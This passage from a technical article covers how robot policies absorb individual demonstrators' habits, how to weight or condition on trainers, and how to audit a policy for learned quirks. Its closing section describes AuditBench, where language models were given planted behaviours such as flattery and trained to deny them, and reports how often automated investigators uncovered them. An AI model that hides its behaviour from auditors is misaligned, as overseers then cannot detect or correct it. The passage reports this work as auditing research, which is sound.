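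Hong gives a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 71%, which treats the 900 choices as independent. The spread in the table implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points between sequences, so with another 30 sequences the average could easily fall between about 59% and 77%. Hong suspects that the action labels left out too much, such as the time, the place and who else was nearby. For robot rollouts, this is a reason to show raters the full video.

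### Avoiding stories fitted to the data

Anyone who watches enough of A's rollouts will find something that looks characteristic of A, but a fluent description of it can be wrong even about plain facts. Badanin had a language model describe the playing style in about 3 million chess records, and only 2.4 million of the descriptions were consistent with the board. Claims about a person's tendencies are harder to check than that.

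Even with clearly defined measures, a researcher who tests many of them can find differences between trainers that don't exist. Suppose two trainers do not differ at all, and a researcher tests 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Comparing four trainers in pairs on the same measures takes 6 × 20 = 120 tests, which would produce six false findings on average if none of the trainers differed.

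The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.0025, and accepts everything up to there. For independent measures, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones at 5% or less. In this invented example, the other 16 p-values are all above 0.05:

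| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |

Without correction the researcher would report four differences. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts three and Bonferroni one.

Corrected limits are hard to meet with few policies. With four policies for each of two trainers, the permutation test described earlier cannot give a p-value below 0.029, so no measure could pass a limit of 0.0025. That would take six policies per trainer. It is more practical to explore freely with the first policies, pick one measure, write down which trainer should score higher on it, and train four new policies per trainer to test that prediction. A single test needs no correction. Because the direction is fixed in advance, all 70 ways of labelling the eight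 new policies count separately, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014.

Some features, such as whether a movement looks hesitant, need human judgement. Raters should score these features in shuffled rollouts without knowing which trainer's policy produced each one, and at least two people should score each rollout so that their agreement can be measured.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) combines these safeguards in an automatic procedure for comparing two language models. Both models answer the same prompts. A third model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a sentence describing how they differ. A fourth then scores answers to other prompts by how well they fit the sentence, without being told which model wrote them. The researchers apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method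 to the results.

To test the procedure, they secretly instructed one of two otherwise identical models to adopt a persona, and repeated this with 36 personas. Nearly every sentence passed the blind test. On average, an answer from the altered model outscored one from the original 94% of the time. But only 65% of the sentences identified the persona. The rest typically described a related but vaguer trait, and still separated the two models 90% of the time.

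A description of a trainer's habit can predict new rollouts well and still be wrong. For example, "A's policy hovers before grasping" may predict well even if trainer A's real habit was waiting for the arm to stop shaking. Deciding between the two descriptions requires situations where they predict different behavior. If A was waiting for the shaking to stop, the policy should hover less when the arm approaches slowly and hardly shakes.

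## Choosing how to train on several people's demonstrations

Large collections of demonstrations usually come from many people, so engineers have to decide how to handle differences between trainers. They can train on everyone's data together, drop some trainers' data or give it less weight, give the policy each trainer's identity as an input, or ask the trainers to work alike from the start. Knowing what a policy learns from the combined data without any intervention helps them choose.

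### What a pooled policy learns

Let w_i be trainer i's share of all recorded steps, and p_i(s) how often situation s occurs in that trainer's recordings. A randomly chosen step comes from trainer i, in situation s, with action a, with probability w_i × p_i(s) × π_i(a|s). Adding this up over the trainers and dividing by the total probability of s gives the action probabilities in the combined data:

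π_pool(a|s) = Σ p(i|s) × π_i(a|s), where p(i|s) = w_i p_i(s) / Σ w_j p_j(s)

Here p(i|s) is the probability that a step recorded in situation s came from trainer i. Behaviour cloning has the lowest loss when the policy matches the data, so this mixture is the pooled policy with the lowest loss. If trainers A and B supply equal amounts of data from the same layouts, the pooled policy lifts the mug by the handle in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of cases, which matches neither trainer's rate. If A supplies three quarters of the data, the figure is 72.5%.

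The shares count recorded steps, so slow trainers get more weight than their number of demonstrations suggests. Of the two trainers described earlier who folded T-shirts, the slower one supplied 16% of the pair's demonstrations but about 40% of their recorded time.

The effect of such a mixture depends on the kind of policy. Suppose a cup has two small handles, 4 cm to either side of its centre, and two trainers provide equal amounts of data, one always grasping at +4 cm and the other at −4 cm. A policy that outputs one position and trains on squared error will learn to predict 0, so the robot reaches for the middle of the cup and misses both handles. Predicting 0 is always 4 cm off, which gives the lowest possible mean squared error, 16. Predicting +4 is exactly right half the time but 8 cm off otherwise, which gives 32. With three times as much data from the first trainer, the robot would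 reach for +2 cm and still miss.

A policy that samples its actions avoids averaging the trainers' actions but may switch between trainers during a run. Suppose two trainers always choose differently at ten points in a task, and their choices leave no visible trace. A policy that sees only the current situation and samples afresh each time follows each trainer with probability 1/2. It follows the same trainer throughout with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 512 runs, even though every demonstration came from a single trainer. Switching is harmless if the choices are independent, but it can ruin a run if one trainer's second step only works after that trainer's first.

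Many robot policies reduce switching by committing to a chunk, a short sequence of actions from a single sample. If each chunk covered five of the ten choices, the policy would stay with one trainer in half its runs. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies in simulation using scripts that imitate how human demonstrations vary. Policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on two tasks, while policies that committed to 25 actions worked. The scripts supplied unlimited fresh data, so a shortage of demonstrations cannot explain the failure. Possible causes include switching between strategies and errors that build up with every new sample.

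A pooled policy can also learn each trainer's style without trainer labels if its inputs indicate which trainer to imitate. If A always recorded in front of a white wall and B in front of a grey one, p(A|s) is 1 at the white wall, and the ideal policy uses the handle 90% of the time there and 20% at the grey wall. The policy's own recent actions can also indicate the trainer. Suppose A hovers before grasping in 90% of demonstrations and B in 20%. After hovering, the probability of A is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, and the policy uses the handle 77% of the time. If it has not hovered, it uses the handle 28% of the time.

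Allshire and colleagues use this effect by giving their policies a few recently executed actions, called a prefix, which discourages switching. A person who briefly takes over the robot can also use the prefix to steer what the policy does next, such as retrying a box flap or moving on. But a policy may follow the prefix and make too little use of its camera images. In one recorded case, the robot missed a bottle and carried on towards the bin with an empty gripper. Cutting the prefix from four actions to one raised completed T-shirt folds from 5 of 10 to 8 of 10, although a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

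### Keeping the best trainer

Training on one skilled person's data avoids the mixture altogether, which is attractive when that person can record enough. This approach can be tested on Robomimic, the set of simulated tasks used earlier to compare skilled and unskilled trainers. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected 50 demonstrations from each of six people (two Better, two Okay and two Worse) and 200 from a single experienced person. The table gives success rates for placing a square nut on a rod, for a policy that sees only the current situation and for one with a memory of recent steps.

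| Demonstrations | Number | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pair | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Better and Okay pairs | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| Better and Worse pairs | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All six people | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One experienced person | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding data from less skilled people hurt the policy without memory and helped the policy with memory. Memory may help a policy tell the trainers apart, but it also helps in many other ways, and the study did not test the reason. Each figure is an average of only three training runs. Still, the bottom row is a good argument for using a single trainer, since 200 demonstrations from one experienced person beat 300 from six people under both methods. The argument is weaker when the best available people have recorded only 100 demonstrations.

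These results are now mainly of historical interest for success rates. In *Drifting Field Policy* (Koo, Park and colleagues, 2026), policies first copied robomimic's six-person data, then practised with a reward for success, and reached an average success rate of about 95% over three tasks, including the square nut. Where a policy can practise like this, differences in the trainers' skill matter less, and the choice of training method depends more on which style people want.

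The best trainer is not always obvious. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, trained a program on robomimic demonstrations with quality labels, then used it to pick the best 50 of 150 demonstrations by people who were not in its training data. It picked 39 from the top quality level, compared with about 18 for random selection. Policies trained on its selection succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a random selection and 46% for all 50 top-level demonstrations. Each quality level in this test came from one person, so the program was in effect choosing a trainer. Every policy was trained on exactly 50 demonstrations, so the results compare ways of choosing 50 but don't show whether discarding the other 100 helped.

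### Weighting trainers by estimated skill

Instead of discarding anyone, a program can estimate each trainer's skill and learn more from the skilled ones. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this using only labels that identify the trainer. Their method, ILEED, assumes a single ideal policy π* that every trainer follows with a different amount of randomness. With |A| possible actions and an expertise ρ_i between 0 and 1, trainer i's action probabilities are

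π_i(a|s) = ρ_i × π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i)/|A|

An expertise of 1 means the trainer follows the ideal policy, π*, and 0 means they choose at random. Training adjusts π* and all the expertise values together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Expertise can also depend on the situation, so the program learns to wash up from one person and to vacuum from another.

The method does very well when its assumption holds. In a simulated obstacle course where one of ten artificial demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost at random, ILEED's policy earned an average reward of 0.91 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.18 for behaviour cloning. The gains were smaller with human data. On robomimic's square nut task, ILEED beat the policy with memory by 3 to 8 percentage points on every subset of the three skill levels, but the two tied at 78.0% on the data from all six people.

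The assumption fails when people have different but equally good styles. With two grips, the formula limits each trainer's handle share to between 50% and the ideal policy's share. A's 90% and B's 20% lie on opposite sides of 50%, so no ideal policy fits both. If the grip were the only choice in the data and both people supplied equal amounts, the best fit would make the handle the ideal grip and put B's expertise near zero. The two people's expected losses would then add up to 1.02, compared with 1.19 if the rim were ideal and A were treated as random. B's mugs reach the shelf just as often as A's, so B gets the low rating only for being less consistent.

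Kuhar and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, arguing that people of equal skill can act very differently, so expertise cannot be estimated reliably without some information about quality.

A more recent method, from *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), has a related weakness. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good and poor behaviour in different proportions. The program learns to predict who supplied each recorded action and uses those predictions to estimate how likely each action is to be good. The policy then practises in simulation with this estimate as its reward. In tests with artificial demonstrators, whose share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, the method earned a reward of 6,085 on a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 1,342 for behaviour cloning and 1,428 for ILEED.

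The program can separate two kinds of behaviour but cannot determine which is good, so an expert checks five examples. Given A's and B's grips, it could fit them perfectly by labelling the handle grip "good" and rating A at 90% and B at 20%. The expert would then have to say which of two equally successful grips is correct. Engineers should check whether people with low ratings fail more often before trusting any such ratings.

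### Keeping several styles in one policy

Pooling everyone's data makes most sense with a policy that can represent several alternatives, called modes, instead of averaging them. This approach needs no labels and, in principle, leaves the robot with a second method if something blocks the first. Using data from six people, Mandlekar and colleagues found that replacing this kind of output with a single predicted action lowered success in a two-armed task by up to 58% in relative terms.

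Later evidence suggests that averaging is a less common problem than the two-handled cup implies. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan and colleagues) compared single-action and generative policies with the same networks across 28 benchmarks. The generative policies did better by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that needed high precision. They still did better when the demonstrations came from a deterministic policy, which left no alternatives to average, although the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8.

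A policy that can represent two ways of doing a task may still learn only one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested this with a T-shaped block that a robot could turn equally well in either direction. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so each training batch was exactly balanced between the two directions. Ten policies trained with different random seeds each turned the block mostly one way, in 97.6% of rollouts on average. Eight of them never used the other direction in 50 rollouts, and the dominant direction varied from seed to seed. A policy trained on pooled demonstrations from one clockwise and one anticlockwise trainer could therefore act like either trainer, depending on the seed. Anyone who trained only one such policy might wrongly conclude that the trainer it resembled had a stronger influence.

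Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to how these policies are trained. A diffusion policy, a common kind of generative policy, learns to turn random noise into an action by removing the noise in steps. Training normally pairs each action with noise at random, so the noise doesn't indicate which mode to produce. They instead pair each action with the noise sample that most resembles it, as far as possible across the batch. The policy can then associate different regions of noise with different modes. This increased the share of the less common mode by a factor of 6 to 15 in three simulated tasks with two modes.

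Sparse data can have the same effect. In an ordinary recording, every situation is slightly different and comes with only one action. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, studied an artificial task with four valid choices. A policy trained on 1,000 situations with one recorded action each memorised a single choice for each situation. When the data instead had ten situations with 100 actions each, the policy spread its choices evenly over all four. One action per situation was enough once there were 100,000 recorded actions.

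One recommendation is to return to the same situation and record several actions from it, which is easy in a simulator. In a study with several trainers, each person could continue from the same saved situation, so that differences between people are directly visible in the data. This may not always be enough, since the T-block data of Zhang and colleagues already contained at least 174 different action sequences from the same starting view, and the standard policies still collapsed.

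Other methods limit or simplify the choice of mode. *MARS Policy* (2026) keeps several modes only at ambiguous points and acts predictably elsewhere. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to propose several action sequences and score each one. Training updates only the proposal closest to the recorded action, so with the two-handled cup one proposal could settle on +4 cm and another on −4 cm. These policies loaded dishes and wiped a whiteboard better than diffusion policies did. But the robot always carries out the highest-scoring proposal, so it may not use each trainer's method as often as it appears in the demonstrations.

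### Giving the policy the trainer's label

Trainer conditioning adds the trainer's label to the policy's inputs. The ideal policy for a given label is π_i(a|s), that person's own action probabilities, instead of the mixture. All trainers share one network, so the policy can imitate a trainer with few demonstrations better by using skills learned from the others. If the label is sometimes left out during training, the policy also learns the mixture and can run without a label. The chess style vectors of Omi and colleagues work similarly, with a learned list of numbers in place of the label.

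Allshire and colleagues tested conditioning with a real robot that folds T-shirts. They began with a policy trained on 7,000 hours of varied robot data and fine-tuned it on the folding demonstrations, adding the trainer's label to the written instruction. They then ran the same network with operator 0's label, with operator 1's label, and with no label. These operators are the faster and slower folders mentioned above. For comparison, the team fine-tuned one policy on everyone's data without labels and another on operator 0's data alone.

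Each condition had ten trials, five with a small blue shirt and five with a large yellow one. Neither shirt had appeared in training. A trial could last up to 390 seconds and earned one point each for picking up the shirt, flattening it, making a proper fold, completing the fold and placing the shirt in the corner.

| Training data | Label during the test | Mean score (out of 5) | Completed | Mean time | Fold quality (high/medium/low) |
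|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with labels | Operator 0 | 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 237 s | 4/3/1 |
| Everyone, with labels | None | 4.4 | 6 of 10 | 247 s | 1/4/1 |
| Everyone, with labels | Operator 1 | 4.0 | 5 of 10 | 277 s | 1/1/3 |
| Everyone, no labels | None | 3.8 | 4 of 10 | 302 s | 2/2/0 |
| Operator 0 only | None | 3.3 | 2 of 10 | 369 s | 1/0/1 |

The design's main strength is that the top three rows come from the same weights, so no label can do better than another just because its network happened to train better. The results also fall in the expected order, with the more skilled person's label first. Allshire and colleagues conclude that the label steers the policy towards the chosen person's style and quality.

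Ten trials are too few to be confident of that. If the labels made no difference, a gap at least as large as 8 against 5 would occur about 35% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.35). Counting only completed folds of medium or high quality gives 7 against 2 (p ≈ 0.07), but this measure was picked after seeing the results. If the true completion rates were 80% and 50%, a study would need about 40 trials per label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

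The times are weak evidence for the claim that operator 1's label makes the robot slower. The averages count each unfinished trial as 390 seconds. If every unfinished trial ran to that limit, the completed trials averaged about 199 seconds with operator 0's label and 164 with operator 1's, and operator 1's overall average would be longer only because more of those trials were unfinished. In the demonstrations, operator 0 averaged 59 seconds and operator 1 averaged 205, a much larger difference and in the opposite direction from the completed trials.

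Even a reliable difference between these labels would not be clear evidence of a quirk. The two operators also differ in skill and in how much they recorded, so the label could be selecting a level of skill. A better test would compare two people with equal success rates who worked on the same robots.

The most interesting possible quirk is that, with operator 0's label, the robot often flattened a partly folded shirt and began again. Allshire and colleagues suggest that operator 0 had stricter standards for moving to the next stage, which the policy copied. This might also explain why the completed trials took longer. But they do not report how often operator 0 did this in the demonstrations, or how often the robot did it with each label.

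Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. In 10 trials that started from half-folded shirts, a policy given no information about the current stage re-flattened the shirts in five, and in four of those it picked up a shirt that was already folded or put away. This never happened when a separate program gave the policy the current stage. A folded shirt and a crumpled one can look alike to the cameras, so the robot may re-flatten because its policy can't tell which stage it has reached. Both explanations could be partly right. Counting re-flattening in both operators' demonstrations, and in rollouts with each label, would help to distinguish them.

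The poor result for operator 0's data alone is also hard to interpret. Allshire and colleagues trained that policy for 30,000 steps instead of 100,000 because it overfitted with longer training. It also had only 19.5 of the roughly 269 hours of folding data. Training a policy on 19.5 hours drawn from all the operators would show whether the small amount of data or the choice of operator was responsible.

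The paper's practical advice to condition on a good trainer instead of discarding everyone else's data has the strongest support. The difference is 8 completions against 2 (p ≈ 0.02), although this is the largest of ten possible comparisons in the table and each policy was trained only once. The paper also concludes that training with labels is "strictly beneficial" even when the robot runs without one. The evidence for this is 6 completions against 4, a gap that would be unremarkable if labels had no effect (p = 0.66). The claim that a label can select a person's style is plausible, but this experiment doesn't prove it.

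Demonstrations can also be labelled by style rather than by the demonstrator's name. *TacStyle* (2026) had a robot wipe surfaces and fold cloth in styles chosen from a learned space of behaviours. Policies given written style descriptions instead did about as well when every style in the data was labelled, but much worse when fewer were. A learned space may therefore suit large datasets in which nobody has described the styles.

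### Asking trainers to work alike

If all trainers lift mugs by the handle, a policy trained on their pooled demonstrations has no conflicting grips to average or switch between. Having trainers use the same technique requires no special training method and can make a small dataset go further. Trainers demonstrate any particular situation only a few times, so if they use several techniques, the policy has little chance of learning the correct proportions. A written procedure is the simplest way to get agreement, and it is much easier to introduce before recording than after.

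The equipment can also encourage people to demonstrate a task in similar ways. Yamaguchi and colleagues present changing what novices see as an alternative to discarding poor demonstrations, which increases the recording time needed for each one kept. Another approach compares new demonstrations with an expert's policy and keeps those that match. When Kuhar and colleagues used such a method as a filter, it picked 23 top-level demonstrations out of 50 and gave a success rate of 38%, while their own program picked 39 and gave 44%. Selecting for similarity to one expert may exclude good demonstrations in another style.

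A shared procedure replaces several people's habits with those of whoever wrote it. It may also leave the robot with no alternative when the standard method is impossible, for example when it has learned to grip a mug by the handle and the handle is against a wall. It is therefore sensible to standardise only the choices that cause trouble when demonstrators make them differently, and to record a few demonstrations of other methods for when the standard one fails.

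### Matching the option to the aim

A team can combine these options, for example by writing a procedure for the dangerous parts of a task, letting trainers choose their own grip, and conditioning the policy on trainer labels. The labels are worth keeping even if the policy isn't conditioned on them, because they are easy to record and an auditor can later use them to compare the trainers' influence.

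| Aim | Option to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The highest success rate, in any style | Pool everyone's data, using memory or action chunks | Whether leaving out the least skilled trainers raises success |
| The same method on every run | A written procedure before recording starts | Whether the robot can cope when that method is blocked |
| One person's style, with plenty of their data | A single-trainer policy | Whether it predicts that person better than a pooled policy does |
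| One person's style, with little of their data | Trainer conditioning | Whether changing only the label changes the behaviour as predicted |
| A good policy from people of very uneven skill | Expertise weighting, or a filter based on some quality labels | Whether the people it rates poorly fail more often |
| Several methods to fall back on | Pooling with a policy that can keep several modes | Whether rollouts from several training seeds actually use them all |

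## Using trainer records to audit a learned policy

An audit is a systematic search for unintended behaviour in a trained system and for its source. If the records show who gave each demonstration, an auditor can check whether an unwanted behaviour came from one person. Researchers can also use the records to test auditors, by giving them a policy with a known quirk and checking whether they find the quirk and its source.

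### Tracing a behaviour to a trainer

Suppose a policy trained on the 480 mug demonstrations from trainers A, B, C and D knocks the mug against the shelf in 22% of rollouts. An auditor could look for the source as follows:

1. Define the behaviour so that anyone can count it, for example as contact between the mug and the shelf's front edge before release.
2. Count it in each trainer's demonstrations, separately for each robot and day.
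3. Retrain several times without the trainer whose rate stands out.
4. Retrain as many times after removing an equal number of other demonstrations.
5. Compare how often the two groups of policies knock the shelf.

Say the auditor finds knocks in 6 of A's 120 demonstrations, 84 of B's, 9 of C's and 6 of D's. If policies reproduce the rate in their training data, each removal has a predictable effect:

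| Demonstrations removed | Demonstrations left | Left with a knock | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 105 | 22% |
| All of B's | 360 | 21 | 6% |
| 30 random ones from each trainer | 360 | about 79 | 22% |
| All of D's | 360 | 99 | 28% |
| Only B's 84 with a knock | 396 | 21 | 5% |

The random removal shows the effect of losing a quarter of the data alone. Removing all of D's demonstrations shows the effect of losing a whole person, since three people's data are less varied than four people's. If the rate falls only when B's demonstrations are removed, they are the likely source.

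The bottom row helps identify what in B's data causes the knocking. If removing all of B's demonstrations stops the knocking but removing only those with a knock does not, the policy may have learned something else from B, such as carrying the mug too low. If only B used a certain robot, that robot could also be the cause.

The predicted gap between removing B's data and removing random data is 16 percentage points. If policies vary as much as in the earlier calculation of detectable differences, eight policies per group with 50 rollouts each should be enough to detect it.

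If the policy takes the trainer's label as an input, switching labels takes less work. The auditor runs the same network with each trainer's label, using many more trials than the ten per label in the T-shirt experiment. More knocks under B's label would show that the network associates knocking with B. Equal rates would not rule out B as the source, because all the labels share one network, so a habit learned from one person can appear under every label.

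### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a large policy many times is expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a demonstration from a single trained policy. Let θ be the policy's learned numbers, ℓ(z; θ) the loss on a training example z, and f(θ) the behaviour of interest. The influence of z on f is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here ∇ℓ describes how the loss on z changes with θ, and ∇f describes how the behaviour changes with θ. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves around θ, and so how strongly the rest of the data constrain θ. Dividing the influence by the number of examples and reversing its sign estimates how f would change if z were absent. *TUCO* (2026), which applies the method to simulated robot demonstrations, states that the formula requires a twice continuously differentiable loss and an invertible H. Large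 networks meet these conditions only approximately.

The estimate is good for one demonstration but poor for a large group, and a trainer's whole contribution is usually a large group. Suppose a policy learns a single number, the average carrying height over ten demonstrations, which is 20 cm. If one demonstration was at 38 cm, the formula predicts that removing it would lower the average by 18/10 = 1.8 cm. The true figure is 2.0 cm. If three of the ten were at 38 cm, adding up their influences predicts a drop of 5.4 cm, but removing all three lowers the average by 7.7 cm.

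Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, adapted the method to robots, where success depends on a whole run of actions. They first let the policy perform the task and score each rollout R = 1 for success or −1 for failure. They then compute how much each step of a demonstration influenced the probability of each action in the rollout. A demonstration's score is

average over rollouts of [R × (sum of these influences) / (number of steps in the demonstration)]

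A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely. The derivation works for any number R assigned to a rollout, so an auditor could set R to 1 for rollouts with a knock and 0 for the rest, then add up the demonstrations' scores by trainer. Agia and colleagues used success and failure in their experiments.

In one CUPID experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The robot slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up and moved it in the rest. The trained policy always slid the bin, and it failed every time after the researchers shifted the weight inside. CUPID linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies retrained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded 84–88% of the time.

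In another experiment, a robot pulled a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, and each method appeared more often with a particular background colour. The policy succeeded in only 44% of trials. It often failed because it pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when another book was stacked on top. Training on CUPID's selection raised the success rate to 84%. Trainers could easily differ in whether they prefer to slide bins or pull books horizontally, although this study traced strategies, not individual trainers.

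The ranking of demonstrations settled after 25–50 rollouts on two simulated tasks and 50–100 on a harder one. Computing the scores for a full dataset takes about as much compute as training the policy, but much less than retraining it for every suspect. For a robot model with billions of parameters, *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut the computation from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours, mainly by compressing the gradients and approximating H.

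Their real-robot results also show why the equal-removal control matters. Over six tasks with 25 trials each, a policy trained on all 720 demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. Removing a random third of the demonstrations lowered this to 50%, while removing a third chosen by influence raised it to 68%. If the trials are independent, the gain over the full dataset could be chance (p ≈ 0.15), but the gain over random removal probably isn't (p ≈ 0.002). An auditor who removed one trainer's demonstrations and compared the new policy only with the one trained on the full dataset could mistake the effect of having less data for an effect of that trainer.

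Influence scores are most useful for choosing which trainer to investigate. Group estimates can be far off, so a finding that might affect someone's job should also be supported by retraining.

### Language models that learned their annotators

Researchers used equal-sized controls to study personal habits in language data well before these robot experiments. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant examined three datasets of questions or statements written by paid annotators. They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to choose the right answers. Then they added each annotator's ID to the input, and separately tested the model on groups of five annotators whose work it had never seen.

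| Dataset | Accuracy without IDs | Accuracy with IDs | Change for unseen annotators, compared with a random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23 to −12 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | −10 to +7 points |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | −5 to +3 points |

The improvement with annotator IDs on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The model was able to identify some of the most prolific annotators from their writing alone. It had trouble with all five groups of unseen annotators in OpenBookQA, but the results for the other datasets were mixed.

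A drop in accuracy could mean that the annotators left out of training wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10–30% of one annotator's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. Accuracy on that annotator's remaining questions rose by 10–20 points for each of the five most prolific annotators in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If those questions had merely been harder, a few examples would not have helped so much. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples from 380 people.

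One can run the same experiment with robot demonstrations by holding out all of one trainer's demonstrations and comparing the result with a random split of equal size. A language model that relies on its annotators' habits gives wrong answers to other people's questions, but a robot can shelve mugs well with a grip that the held-out trainer never uses.

### A blind test for auditors

An audit method that finds a quirk in a policy may be right or may have produced a plausible story. Policies with known quirks make it possible to tell. The test would work like this:

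1. Choose ten pairs of trainers whose policies differ in a confirmed habit, and write each habit down in advance.
2. Train new policies on each person's demonstrations and record rollouts from the same starting layouts.
3. Show the auditors the rollouts without names, along with a few recordings of each trainer for reference. The auditors see nothing else of the policies.
4. Ask which policy learned from which trainer, and what the habit is.

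If the pairs are independent, someone guessing has a probability of (10 + 1)/2¹⁰, or about 1%, of getting at least nine of the ten right. But if all ten pairs compared A with B, an auditor who noticed one accidental cue, such as the angle of A's camera, could get them all right.

A test with ten pairs can confirm that an excellent auditor is better than chance, but a good auditor will often fail it. If the pass mark is nine, an auditor who is right 80% of the time passes only 38% of the time. With 20 pairs and a pass mark of 15, the same auditor passes 80% of the time and a guesser passes 2% of the time.

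Someone needs to mark the descriptions separately by comparing them with the habits written down beforehand, because an auditor may match policies by their general speed without noticing the habit. Including some pairs of policies trained on two halves of one person's demonstrations also helps, because auditors who confidently describe different trainers' habits in those pairs are inventing them.

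No published study appears to have run this test with policies trained by different people, though a few come close. In *i-Sim2Real* (2022), five people trained table-tennis robots, then played against their own models and some of the others' in random order without knowing which was which. The study measured rally length, and the players did not guess who had trained each model. In *The Imitator Game* (2026), evaluators watched a demonstration and two anonymous rollouts from different models, then rated how well each rollout imitated the demonstration. The study compared the models' ability to imitate, not the trainers' habits.

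The closest automated version uses language models as teachers. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small student models, each on text from one of five larger models, and used a classifier to identify the teacher from the student's output. Text similarity hardly helped, but using patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, the classifier identified the teacher about 50–70% of the time, depending on the task, versus 20% by guessing.

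*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that picked the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven publicly available student models tested. But the teacher was DeepSeek-R1 every time, so those results alone cannot rule out that the method favours DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy also fell to zero when the method had the teacher's final answers but not its written reasoning.

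### When style and source come apart

Matching by style can identify the wrong source if one teacher imitates another. In an August 2026 experiment, researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 1,000 requests while imitating one another. They then fine-tuned three other language models on the answers, in 36 combinations of teacher, imitated model, student and method of imitation.

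After training on answers in which a teacher imitated another model, the students' writing moved towards the imitated model by about 11 percentage points. This was measured with a classifier that could tell the three teachers' ordinary answers apart 82% of the time. But when asked who they were, the students named the imitated model only 0.3 points more often than after training on the teacher's ordinary answers (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2). They named the family of the model that wrote the answers about 18 points more often than students trained on human answers did. So the students' writing style and claimed identity suggested different models. Most combinations had only one training run, although repeats of one of the strongest gave a similar result.

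People could also pass habits to each other. If B learned to use the robot by watching A, B's demonstrations may contain A's way of approaching the mug. An auditor who relies on style would then attribute B's policy to A, while the records would correctly show that B supplied the data. Both the resemblance to A and the records are useful, because retraining without A's demonstrations would not remove a habit that A had passed on to B.

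The identity result probably does not carry over to human trainers. The student models may have been trained on a great deal of text by and about GPT, Claude and Gemini before the experiment, so they could already connect a way of writing with a name. A robot policy has normally had no earlier data from trainer B, and it cannot name its trainer. Teacher models can also produce thousands of answers under identical conditions, without the practice, fatigue and differences in equipment that affect people's demonstrations. They are therefore useful for checking whether a matching method works at all, but its accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on people.

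### How well auditors find habits in language models

The best evidence on how well auditors can name a learned behaviour comes from language models in which researchers deliberately planted one. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models with 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the rest from synthetic documents, which are invented reports that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

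A language model acting as an automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Averaged across its tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confessing.

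Those two groups differ in both kinds of training, so the gap overstates the effect of demonstrations. When models had the weaker training against confessing and the investigator could use only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 40.2% of runs on document-trained models and 33.5% on demonstration-trained ones. Some tools widened the gap. One of the most effective got models to continue raw text, which works well if a model has read documents describing its own behaviour. A policy trained only on demonstrations, as is normal in robotics, has no such description to repeat.

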